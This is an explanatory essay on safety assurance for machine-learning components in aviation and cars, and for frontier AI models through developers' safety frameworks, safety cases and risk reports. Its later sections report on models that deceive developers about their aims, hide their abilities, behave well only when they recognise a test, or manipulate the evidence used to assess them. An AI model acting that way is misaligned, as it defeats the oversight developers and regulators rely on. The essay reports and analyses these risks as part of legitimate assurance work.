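Suppose an emergency brake is required to act when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away. A programmer writes a line of code for that requirement, a reviewer can point to the line, and a test can run it. If the tests never reach some other line, either a requirement is missing or the line should not be there. Development assurance in aviation relies on both tracing requirements to code and looking for code that the tests never reach.

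Tracing to requirements and measuring test coverage do not work as checks on a neural network, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Engineers cannot link an individual weight to a requirement. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next input.

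Nobody can test every possible input to an image-recognition network. A greyscale image of just 100 × 100 pixels with 256 shades has about 10^24,082 possible versions. Nearly all are noise that no camera would produce, but nobody can specify which ones are real street scenes, and failures can be scattered anywhere among them. A network may recognise a pedestrian in a grey coat at 30 m and miss the same person at 32 m. An engineer who finds this failure cannot trace it to a faulty line of code, which might have revealed others like it.

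Redundancy helps less than it seems to. Suppose a car has two separately trained pedestrian detectors that each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same person about once in 10,000 times. But some people are harder to see than others. Say 5% of pedestrians are in low sun, where each detector misses 18%, while in other light each misses 0.1%. Each detector's average is still 1%, but the chance that both miss is

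0.05 × 0.18² + 0.95 × 0.001² = 0.0016

or about one person in 600, which is 16 times as often. The two detectors in this example have no fault in common. They fail together only because both find the same scenes difficult, and training them on the same images would probably make this worse.

Retraining can also introduce new failures while fixing old ones. Suppose a detector misses 1,000 of the 100,000 pedestrians in a test set. Engineers retrain it with more pictures of low sun, and it then misses 900. The new version may have fixed 400 of the old misses and introduced 300 new ones. With conventional software, engineers can often show that a change cannot affect most functions, but retraining can change every weight, so they have to test everything again. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that even moving an unchanged network from the powerful computers used for training to a small one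 on an aircraft can introduce subtle differences.

### The "4+1" principles

Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, distilled existing standards and good practice into principles that they call the "immutable core of any software safety justification". There are four of them, plus one about how much confidence the others need. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) apply these "4+1" principles to AI-based systems. For a conventional brake and a learned pedestrian detector, the principles work out roughly as follows:

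| Principle | Conventional brake software | Learned pedestrian detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Safety requirements address the software's contribution to hazards | "Brake if a collision is less than 1.5 s away" | "Miss at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians within 40 m", without a full definition of a pedestrian |
| 2. The intent survives as engineers break the requirements down | Reviewers follow each requirement to the code | The training examples carry the intent, and gaps in them are easy to overlook |
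| 3. The software satisfies the requirements | Tests and code analysis | Tests give an error rate for scenes like the tested ones |
| 4. Engineers find and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software | Code review and coverage checks | Nobody can find hidden behaviour by reading the weights |
| +1. Confidence matches the risk | More rigorous methods for more dangerous functions | No agreed methods for the most dangerous functions |

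Engineers can still write safety requirements for a detector and test whether it meets them, although the requirements and tests become statistical. They can also still use aviation's method of listing the effects of failures, since "misses a pedestrian" covers every miss, whatever its cause.

Preserving a requirement's intent is harder. Suppose one pedestrian in 2,000 uses a wheelchair, and the training images contain almost no wheelchairs. A network that missed every wheelchair user could still pass the test, because those misses would amount to only half the permitted miss rate of 1 in 1,000. The people who wrote the requirement meant it to include wheelchair users, but no step between the requirement and the weights would have shown that the network ignored them. With conventional code, a reviewer might have noticed a rule that excluded them.

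### Causal models of the environment

Burton and colleagues propose modelling causes and effects in the environment as one remedy. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) describes models of the environment, the context and the system's internal state that people can interpret and computers can check. These models define when the system can operate safely.

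In a structural causal model, an equation links each variable to its direct causes. Take the camera that missed pedestrians in low sun in the UL 4600 example. The height of the sun and the direction of the street determine the glare, and the glare affects whether the camera misses someone. A simple version gives

miss rate = P(miss | low sun) × P(low sun) + P(miss | other light) × P(other light)

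The camera missed one in ten pedestrians in low sun and about one in 5,000 otherwise. The share of pedestrians in low sun rose from 0.4% in summer to 2.5% in October, which raises the overall miss rate from six to 27 per 10,000. A team with this model could have predicted October's figure in July from a street map and a table of sunset times.

The model also helps the team choose a response. If the raw data showed that misses were concentrated in the evening rush hour, the operator might keep its cars off the road at that time all year. The causal model shows that the rush hour matters only when the sun is low and the street faces it.

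Burton and colleagues expect some uncertainty to remain. A model can predict the effects of low sun only if it includes low sun as a variable, so an incomplete list of hazards leads to an incomplete list of variables. The team also has to estimate each equation from limited data, and again after retraining, because a new network may respond to glare differently.

Another approach is to train a network to do well under the worst of many possible mixes of data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that the resulting network may be too conservative to perform well, and lists the need for new learning algorithms for safety-critical scenarios as a research gap.

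### The new documents and their status

Regulators and standards bodies have been adapting the older rules to learned components. At the beginning of December 2026, most of this work was unfinished:

| Document | Purpose | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification for AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
| NPA 2025-07 | EASA's proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation | Published for comment in November 2025, still a proposal in September 2026 |
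| EASA's AI concept paper | Guidance for manufacturers until there are rules | Issue 02 final since March 2024; Proposed Issue 03 out since June 2026, with comments due by 12 August |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Joint SAE and EUROCAE standard for learned components in aviation | Draft |

The joint standard is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target date of June 2026, with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot still to address. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026.

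ISO/PAS 8800 covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by an AI element's inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors, according to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*. Its scope therefore includes a camera-based neural network that works as designed but misses people in low sun. The document complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows why carmakers need more than the older fault analysis in ISO 26262. Its example, from the chipmaker Qualcomm, is a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A learned perception component checks whether the lane markings and the road's shape are good enough. Under ISO 26262, the function got the lowest rating, which requires no special safety measures, partly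 because the driver remains responsible. An analysis under ISO 21448 found that the same function could cause severe injuries if it switched on in the wrong place.

The low rating also depends on how often the dangerous situation occurs. In the ISO 26262 rating table, a hazard with the same severity and controllability would get a higher rating if the situation were moderately common. Abbaspour and colleagues want developers to examine AI components whatever their rating, and suggest diverse sensing to keep the car within its operational design domain. Many safety arguments assume that a car will stay within that domain, and in their example a learned component checks whether it has.

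NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as not tied to any particular technology, with an emphasis on transparency, human oversight and safety over the life of the system. Rules for particular parts of aviation are to follow. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such rules.

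**EASA's concept paper** extends development assurance to *learning assurance*, in which a manufacturer shows that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the component handles new inputs. The final Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA (2026) describes Proposed Issue 03 as adding reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent.

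ARP6983/ED-324 takes a similar approach, but its first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before release and do not change in service. The draft also excludes functions at levels A and B, aviation's most rigorous development levels, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic (A) or hazardous (B). It covers levels C and D, for major and minor failures.

### How they treat the unknown

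The table compares the documents on the points that matter most for unlisted failures. EASA's column combines the concept paper with the framework the agency presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September (EASA, 2026).

| | ISO/PAS 8800 | EASA's framework | ARP6983/ED-324 draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational design domain | Follows from the safety analysis of the vehicle | The applicant defines the limits of the system and of the learned component | System requirements set the limits for the learned component |
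| Data coverage | Guidance on collecting and checking datasets | Data must represent the domain, with no critical gaps or biases | Quality criteria, with separate data for training, validation and testing |
| Generalisation | Tests against the AI safety requirements | A numerical bound on performance with new data | Verification at the required performance level |
| Monitoring in use | Guidance on measures during operation | Recording data and detecting drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour | Main steps end with integration into the larger system |
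| Residual risk | Works with the acceptance criteria of ISO 21448 | Extra safety measures if nobody can fully explain the network | Not for use above level C |

Requiring a dataset to have no critical gaps is close to requiring it to be complete. Engineers can check how well the data cover the conditions they have listed, but even that is difficult. Eight conditions with five values each give 390,625 combinations, so a million images would provide fewer than three per combination on average. If nobody has listed glare as a condition, the check cannot show that it is missing.

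A machine-learning component's operating domain is easier to define when the component has only a few inputs. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines the domain of an aircraft component in terms of its data, and contrasts this with practice for self-driving cars. If a network receives only altitude, weight and temperature, engineers can write down its domain as three ranges and the ways the inputs depend on one another, but they cannot do this for camera images.

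A numerical bound on generalisation holds only for conditions like those in which the test data were collected. In two summer weeks, the camera in the earlier example would miss about 12 of 20,000 pedestrians. The Poisson calculation gives a 95% upper limit of 9.7 misses per 10,000, which would support the claim of at most 1 in 1,000. That limit was correct for summer light, but in October the rate was 27 per 10,000. Teams can also overestimate how much data they have by counting frames. A pedestrian who stays in view for four seconds appears in 120 frames at 30 frames per second, but counts as only about one independent test.

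The EU's Horizon Europe programme funded a two-year research project on these problems. One of the project's three tasks, according to EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, was to find methods for checking that data are complete and representative, including for rare cases. But Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods manufacturers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

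The FAA focuses more on the finished network than on the process that produced it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it wants requirements and evidence for each deployed model, covering its precision, expected error, confidence level, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and data coverage. This emphasis is sensible because a careful process can still produce a bad network. However, the FAA uses "unintended behaviour" to mean the network's output for inputs outside its operational design domain. If the domain includes low sun, a pedestrian missed in low sun would count as an error in the intended behaviour. Manufacturers therefore also need to look for clusters of errors inside the domain, because an average error rate can hide them.

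The level C limit does more to control unlisted failures than any of the data requirements. It takes 300,000 hours of testing to show with 95% confidence that a major failure condition meets aviation's limit, and 3 billion hours for a catastrophic one. Regulators do not apply these limits directly to software errors, but the difference in testing time is a good reason to begin with less dangerous functions.

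### A pedestrian detector and an end-to-end driver

The methods used in place of a complete list of failures work much better for some learned systems than for others. One car might have a human driver and an emergency brake that can be triggered by either of two systems: a neural network, fixed after training, that detects pedestrians in camera images, and a separate radar system that runs conventional code. Another car might have no driver and a single *end-to-end* network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands. Many real systems fall between these two designs.

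Bounding the error rate statistically is much easier for the detector than for an end-to-end network. Engineers can test the detector on stored recordings because its output doesn't affect where the pedestrians in them appear. Detecting about 3,000 independent pedestrians without a miss would support a claim that it misses at most 1 in 1,000, provided those pedestrians represent real use. An end-to-end network's commands change what its cameras record next, so a recording of an earlier drive soon stops matching what the cameras would have recorded with a new version driving. Engineers therefore have to test the network on the road or in a simulator that reacts realistically, and count outcomes such as crashes. Waymo's crash record shows that a large fleet can provide enough data to bound the rate of serious injuries, but most of that data came after release and covers many versions of the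 software.

The discovery rate is also easier to interpret for the detector than for an end-to-end network. To recognise a surprise, a team needs written requirements and a description of the environment to compare it with. For each missed pedestrian, engineers can check whether their description covers that distance, light, clothing and posture. An end-to-end network has few written requirements for the steps between the image and the steering wheel, so analysts could count almost every mistake as a new gap or almost none of them. The Good–Turing estimate would vary with that choice. Grouping mistakes by whether one fix would handle them doesn't help much, because it is unclear which mistakes retraining will affect.

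Fail-safe design makes the largest difference. If the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the radar misses one in 100 of those, both miss the same pedestrian about once in 100,000. Low sun does not affect radar, so a camera and a radar are less likely to fail together than two camera networks, though the team still has to measure how often both fail at once. Limiting braking also reduces the harm from false alarms, whatever causes them.

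A conventional monitor could help the end-to-end car too, for example by stopping it when lidar detects any object in its path. That would prevent some collisions even if nobody knew why the network had failed to brake. But it would not stop the car from passing a school bus with flashing lights or driving into an empty lane that workers had closed. A monitor that could recognize those situations would need much of the same learned perception as the main system, and might make the same mistakes. Stopping can also be the wrong response, for example on a railway crossing.

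Both are hard to correct in the field, but the detector's engineers can at least run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine every pedestrian whom only the new version misses. Retraining the end-to-end network with new data about closed lanes might change how the car behaves near school buses. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the car has 2,000 behaviours that matter for safety and that retraining has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spoiling each one. Each release would then spoil two on average, and the developer would need good tests of all 2,000 to find them. This would make quick repairs risky, although a hazard in a large fleet needs to be fixed quickly to protect people.

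### Whether the substitutes suffice for narrow, frozen components

The best evidence that they can suffice comes from a very modest system. Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA and Collins agreed on how the company could show compliance. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The function is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Being only a small part of a larger system did not exempt the network from any of the usual assurance requirements.

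Engineers can presumably use the slower algorithm to calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with this network's answer, so they don't need a list of reasons why the network might give bad advice. If the network had five inputs with 20 settings each, a computer could check all 3.2 million combinations. The network could still behave oddly between those settings, so engineers would also need to limit how sharply its output can change. The network does not change in service, so the results stay valid as long as its inputs and task remain the same. For a component like this, the test evidence may even be more direct than for conventional software at the same level, where regulators rely heavily on records of careful development.

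A supporter could extend this argument to the pedestrian detector. Engineers can state a testable error rate, the radar works differently from the detector, the driver is still in charge, and the developer can withdraw the function if monitoring shows it performs badly. Unlisted causes of failure would matter only if they were common enough to show up in testing or also defeated the other protections.

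One objection is that the level C limit in the draft ARP6983/ED-324 protects people only if the manufacturer has correctly judged what happens when a learned component is wrong, including how pilots will respond. The draft relies on severity ratings from a functional hazard assessment to keep learned components away from dangerous functions. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. MCAS did not use machine learning, but a learned function with the same rating would fall within the level C limit.

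Drivers and pilots may also become less reliable as a fallback when the component works well. EASA notes that people may trust AI systems too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". If the emergency brake works 999 times out of 1,000, drivers may pay less attention and miss the one failure. Neither tests of the network alone nor data collected before drivers got used to the brake would reveal this.

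A frozen network also operates in a world that keeps changing. It may do well on every kind of road user in its training data and then encounter a new type of electric scooter. The developer must either leave the network as it is, which lets its performance decline, or retrain it, which weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

Experts have not settled how much evidence is enough. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report published in June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. The SAE and EUROCAE committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

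The objections matter little for the altitude adviser, which has few inputs and whose mistakes a pilot can ignore, but they are much more serious for cameras on public roads. The case for the detector depends mostly on how safe the car would be without it. Engineers can follow the FAA's approach to microchips and assume the worst, for example that the network misses every pedestrian in low sun and brakes for no reason as often and as hard as the design allows. If the radar, the driver and the limit on braking still keep the risk acceptable, the developer does not need to know every way the network can fail. Otherwise, the developer is relying on the network's measured error rate and needs evidence that it will hold in conditions nobody thought to test.

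## Frontier models: what is used in place of a catalogue

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available. Unlike the altitude adviser, it has no fixed task. One customer may use it to write software, another to plan a chemistry experiment and another to manage a company's email. Nobody can write a useful operational design domain for all these uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's capabilities also depend on how people prompt it, which tools it has and which other systems it works with. It adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

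Developers instead start with a few catastrophes and ask whether a model could contribute to them. This resembles aviation's list of effects, because "helps someone make a biological weapon" covers every prompt that might have that result. But aircraft engineers build their list by going through every function of the airplane, and nobody can list everything a general-purpose model can do.

### How safety frameworks work

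A *frontier safety framework* is a company's policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one. For biological weapons, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The company describes a threat, such as people with an undergraduate science degree making a weapon that could kill a great many people.
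2. It sets a *capability threshold*. In Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help" such people make or obtain the weapon and use it.
3. It tests the model, for example by comparing how far novices get with and without it.
4. If the model may have crossed the threshold, the company adds safeguards. These can include *classifiers*, which are programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones, and protection against theft of the model's weights.
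5. Senior managers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed areas | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
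| Thresholds | A written description for each area | "High" and "critical" levels | "Critical capability levels" |
| Response | The company's own plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry | Safeguards before release at "high", and during development at "critical" | Security measures, and a review of the safety case before release |
| Risks outside the list | Usage rules and research on social effects; risk reports must explain how Anthropic chose its threats | Research categories for less understood risks, such as a model hiding its abilities | Continued research into other areas of severe risk |

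Cyberattacks are on OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's lists but not among Anthropic's thresholds, and only Google DeepMind lists manipulation. When two analyses of the same braking system differed, each had probably missed something. The companies may have missed risks too, but a company may also have left one out deliberately because it considers the harm less than catastrophic or deals with it under another policy.

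OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The measurability requirement is practical because a threshold that nobody can test will never trigger a safeguard. But it also keeps even a serious danger off the main list until somebody invents a test for it. OpenAI's research categories cover some of these dangers, but not the ones that nobody has thought of.

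Thresholds are hard to apply even to listed risks. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. If a company responds to "cannot rule out" as it would to a confirmed crossing, it assumes the worst when it is uncertain, similar to how the FAA assumes that every failure of a microchip is dangerous.

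Anthropic has also changed how it plans to respond when a model crosses a capability threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026, it has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

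That argument may be right about the world's total risk, but it makes the acceptance criterion depend partly on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic must still report the absolute risk from its models, and its board and an oversight trust must approve a risk report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision.

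Anthropic has issued five versions of the policy since February and publishes the changes to each (Anthropic, 2026). Frequent revision lets the company correct bad thresholds, but it could also let the company move a threshold just before a model crosses it. The published changes help anyone checking for this.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose *systemic risks*, meaning risks of large-scale harm to people or society. A company can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and following its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025.

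The chapter specifies four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. They start with broad kinds of harm, including harm to public health, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and list the risks their model could create. They then decide which of these risks are systemic and write scenarios showing how each could cause harm.

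Model evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. This testing is closer to ISO 21448's search for unknown hazardous scenarios than anything in the three company frameworks above. However, it is part of analysing risks that the company has already identified. A tester looking into cyberattacks may discover a new way for the model to break into a computer without learning anything about the model's effect on financial markets.

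To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company defines measurable *risk tiers* based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. For risks other than the four specified ones, the company can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must add a safety margin for uncertainty, and it may go ahead only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Judging the overall risk avoids checking each hazard separately and never adding them up. But the company chooses the tiers, and it cannot define them for a risk that nobody has identified.

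Signatories must also report serious incidents that their model may have caused. The deadline runs from when the company learns of the model's involvement:

| Incident | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

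The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Because these reports mostly reveal problems after they have happened, signatories also have to monitor their models after release and update their risk assessment if something materially undermines it. For their most capable models, they generally have to send an updated report every six months even if nothing has gone wrong.

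OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit the Code and California law, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as its foundation. Anthropic also plans to use separate documents where the law requires more than its own policy. To learn how a company looks for unlisted risks, a reader may therefore need more than its main framework.

### Scores for finding unknown risks

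Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, tested how much the twelve frameworks committed companies to do. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from combining every company's best commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
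| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. Most companies scored close to zero on identifying unknown risks. The criteria covered *open-ended red teaming*, in which testers explore a model without being limited to dangers chosen in advance. For example, they might spend a week giving the model ordinary office work and following up anything odd, whereas a test for biological weapons might ask it 500 questions about viruses.

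Stelling and colleagues give good reasons for doing this search before release. Some harms may be irreversible, so a developer that waits for accidents may not get many chances to learn from them. Abilities can also appear unexpectedly, and a model might conceal what it can do.

The scores measure written commitments, so a company that does a lot of open-ended testing without promising to would score badly. They also reflect whether a commitment exists more than how good it is, and scoring 780 combinations of company and criterion involves subjective judgement. SaferAI staff also helped write the framework the benchmark is based on. The low scores are therefore strong evidence that outsiders could not hold companies to a search for unknown risks, but only weak evidence of how much the companies searched.

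Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Version 3.4 includes plans to systematically assess how Claude models behave, and these assessments could well reveal something unexpected. But the policy requires Anthropic only to document its criteria for choosing threats and to cover at least the listed ones.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

The frameworks increasingly refer to safety cases. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument that developers use in them. An *inability* argument claims that the model can't do something dangerous. A *control* argument claims that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model were capable of it. An *alignment* argument claims that the model is unlikely to try. Inability arguments are the simplest, but they cover only the abilities that somebody has tested. A control such as cutting off internet access can also stop unforeseen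 attacks that need the internet.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. It says that too many proposals start only once the model is finished, and conclude that the model is safe because the developer could not find a problem. It notes that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are only part of the argument.

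Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer withdraws the model. Managers would consider the hazards of a new design before building it, such as the risk that a more capable model's reasoning becomes harder to read. Engineers could change the training to limit what the model learns about dangerous weapons. The team would identify hazards, assess and control them, set an acceptable level of risk and keep monitoring. The paper illustrates the process with two hazards: a model that deceives its developers about its aims, and one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction.

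Starting early would also help with unlisted failures. If a developer removes weapons research from the training data, the model may lack that knowledge whichever prompt a user tries. But careful development can't replace testing as far as it can for engines. Engineers choose an engine's parts for known reasons, while AI developers choose the data and training method without fully knowing what behaviour will result.

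Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers build a good safety case by collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that the criticism applies to documents written to justify a decision already made. This is a fair defence of the method, though a company in a hurry could still write a document of that kind.

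They also question a proposal for "risk cases", which resemble Bloomfield and Rushby's countercases. The inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them, and the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. That history is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a well-resourced opposing team would fail to find defeaters.

A named person also has to accept the residual risk and answer for it, as the Nimrod's open hazards show. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. This makes responsibility clear for the company as a whole, but no one is responsible for a threat missing from the assessment until someone adds it.

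A named owner may still sign a document without understanding it, especially if AI wrote much of it and there is pressure to release quickly. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, therefore propose assessing the decision-maker's understanding as well as the safety case. The decision-maker has to understand four things:

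- the safety argument
- the system and where it will operate
- the decision
- why they are framing the decision in this way

For each of these, the decision-maker must be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, which makes 20 combinations to assess. They also record what they don't understand and whether it matters. An assessor might ask an executive to predict what a coding model will do if it loses access to a file it needs. If the executive is confidently wrong, the company learns before any harm occurs that its description of the model is incomplete.

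Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working near people. Applying it led them to change both the system and the safety argument, which is encouraging. But nobody has yet taken the tests of understanding they devised. The exercise also showed that customers like this company need a safety case for the underlying model, but developers do not currently provide one.

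### From listed threats to a rating of "low"

Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, the company has to present evidence about its models, describe its safeguards and assess the remaining risk. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) runs to 186 pages. Its most detailed argument concerns *misalignment*, in which a model acts on aims that its developers did not intend. The corresponding chapter of the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was about "sabotage". The August argument has eight main claims:

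| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment that is *pervasive*, or present in most situations | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| 5. Mitigation of catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
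| 6. Mitigation of catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7. Threat modelling | Sufficient |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately | Low |

Anthropic then assesses particular pathways to harm, lists limitations and gives an overall rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised this rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

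Claims 3, 4 and 6 deal directly with problems that nobody has found, which is unusual and welcome. Anthropic supports claim 3 with four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones each make unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely". Experience with adversarially designed training and a review of how Anthropic trained these particular models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes from all four together that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

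That step depends on how independent the four lines are. Suppose, with invented figures, that earlier models suggest a 10% chance, the two weaker lines each halve the odds, and the assessment of the current models divides them by five. The chance falls to about 0.6%. But if a model can recognise tests and behave well during them, the assessment may add nothing, which leaves the chance at 2.7%. The evidence from earlier models would probably weaken too, because Anthropic presumably judged them with similar tests. Anthropic lists this awareness among its limitations.

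Claim 7 is a sufficiency claim about whatever Anthropic left out. The other seven claims can't establish it, because they all concern misalignment and the routes to harm that Anthropic considered.

The report also contains Claude's review of the argument. A model may notice gaps that people miss, but its approval is poor evidence that it is not misaligned. Anthropic's policy warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, they might manipulate the evidence used to assess them.

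The other ratings rest on less formal arguments. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for automated research stayed at "low" but with less conviction, because models now do so well on the best tests that the results are no longer very informative. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic discovered that its classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. It therefore retroactively worsened its February rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

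That failure involved a listed threat and a listed safeguard. A simple safety performance indicator, such as the share of conversations that the classifiers check, could have revealed it within days. The policy requires Anthropic to disclose noteworthy lapses in its safeguards, so readers of the August report at least learned that the earlier rating had been too favourable.

Ratings in words are also hard to add up. If "low" meant a chance of up to 1% a year, four separate threats rated "low" could together pose a chance of nearly 4% a year, before counting any threat Anthropic had not listed.

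### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed parts of both reports. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the misalignment argument in the August edition. The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight because they had only the internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but required no redactions.

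METR had much more access for its November review of the section on automated research. Anthropic's threshold for this threat includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if the doubling is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. In Anthropic's example, a measure of training effort and efficiency normally grows by a factor of 9 each year. At double the rate, it would make two years of progress in one and grow by a factor of 81 (9 × 9).

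The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less reassuring. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, this would multiply the measure by 76 instead of 81, a difference probably too small to measure reliably.

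METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable". If the report on such a model is heavily redacted, it must go to at least one external reviewer. Reviewers are asked to judge whether the report contains enough information to assess "the identified risks". They may raise a missing threat, but their listed tasks do not include looking for one.

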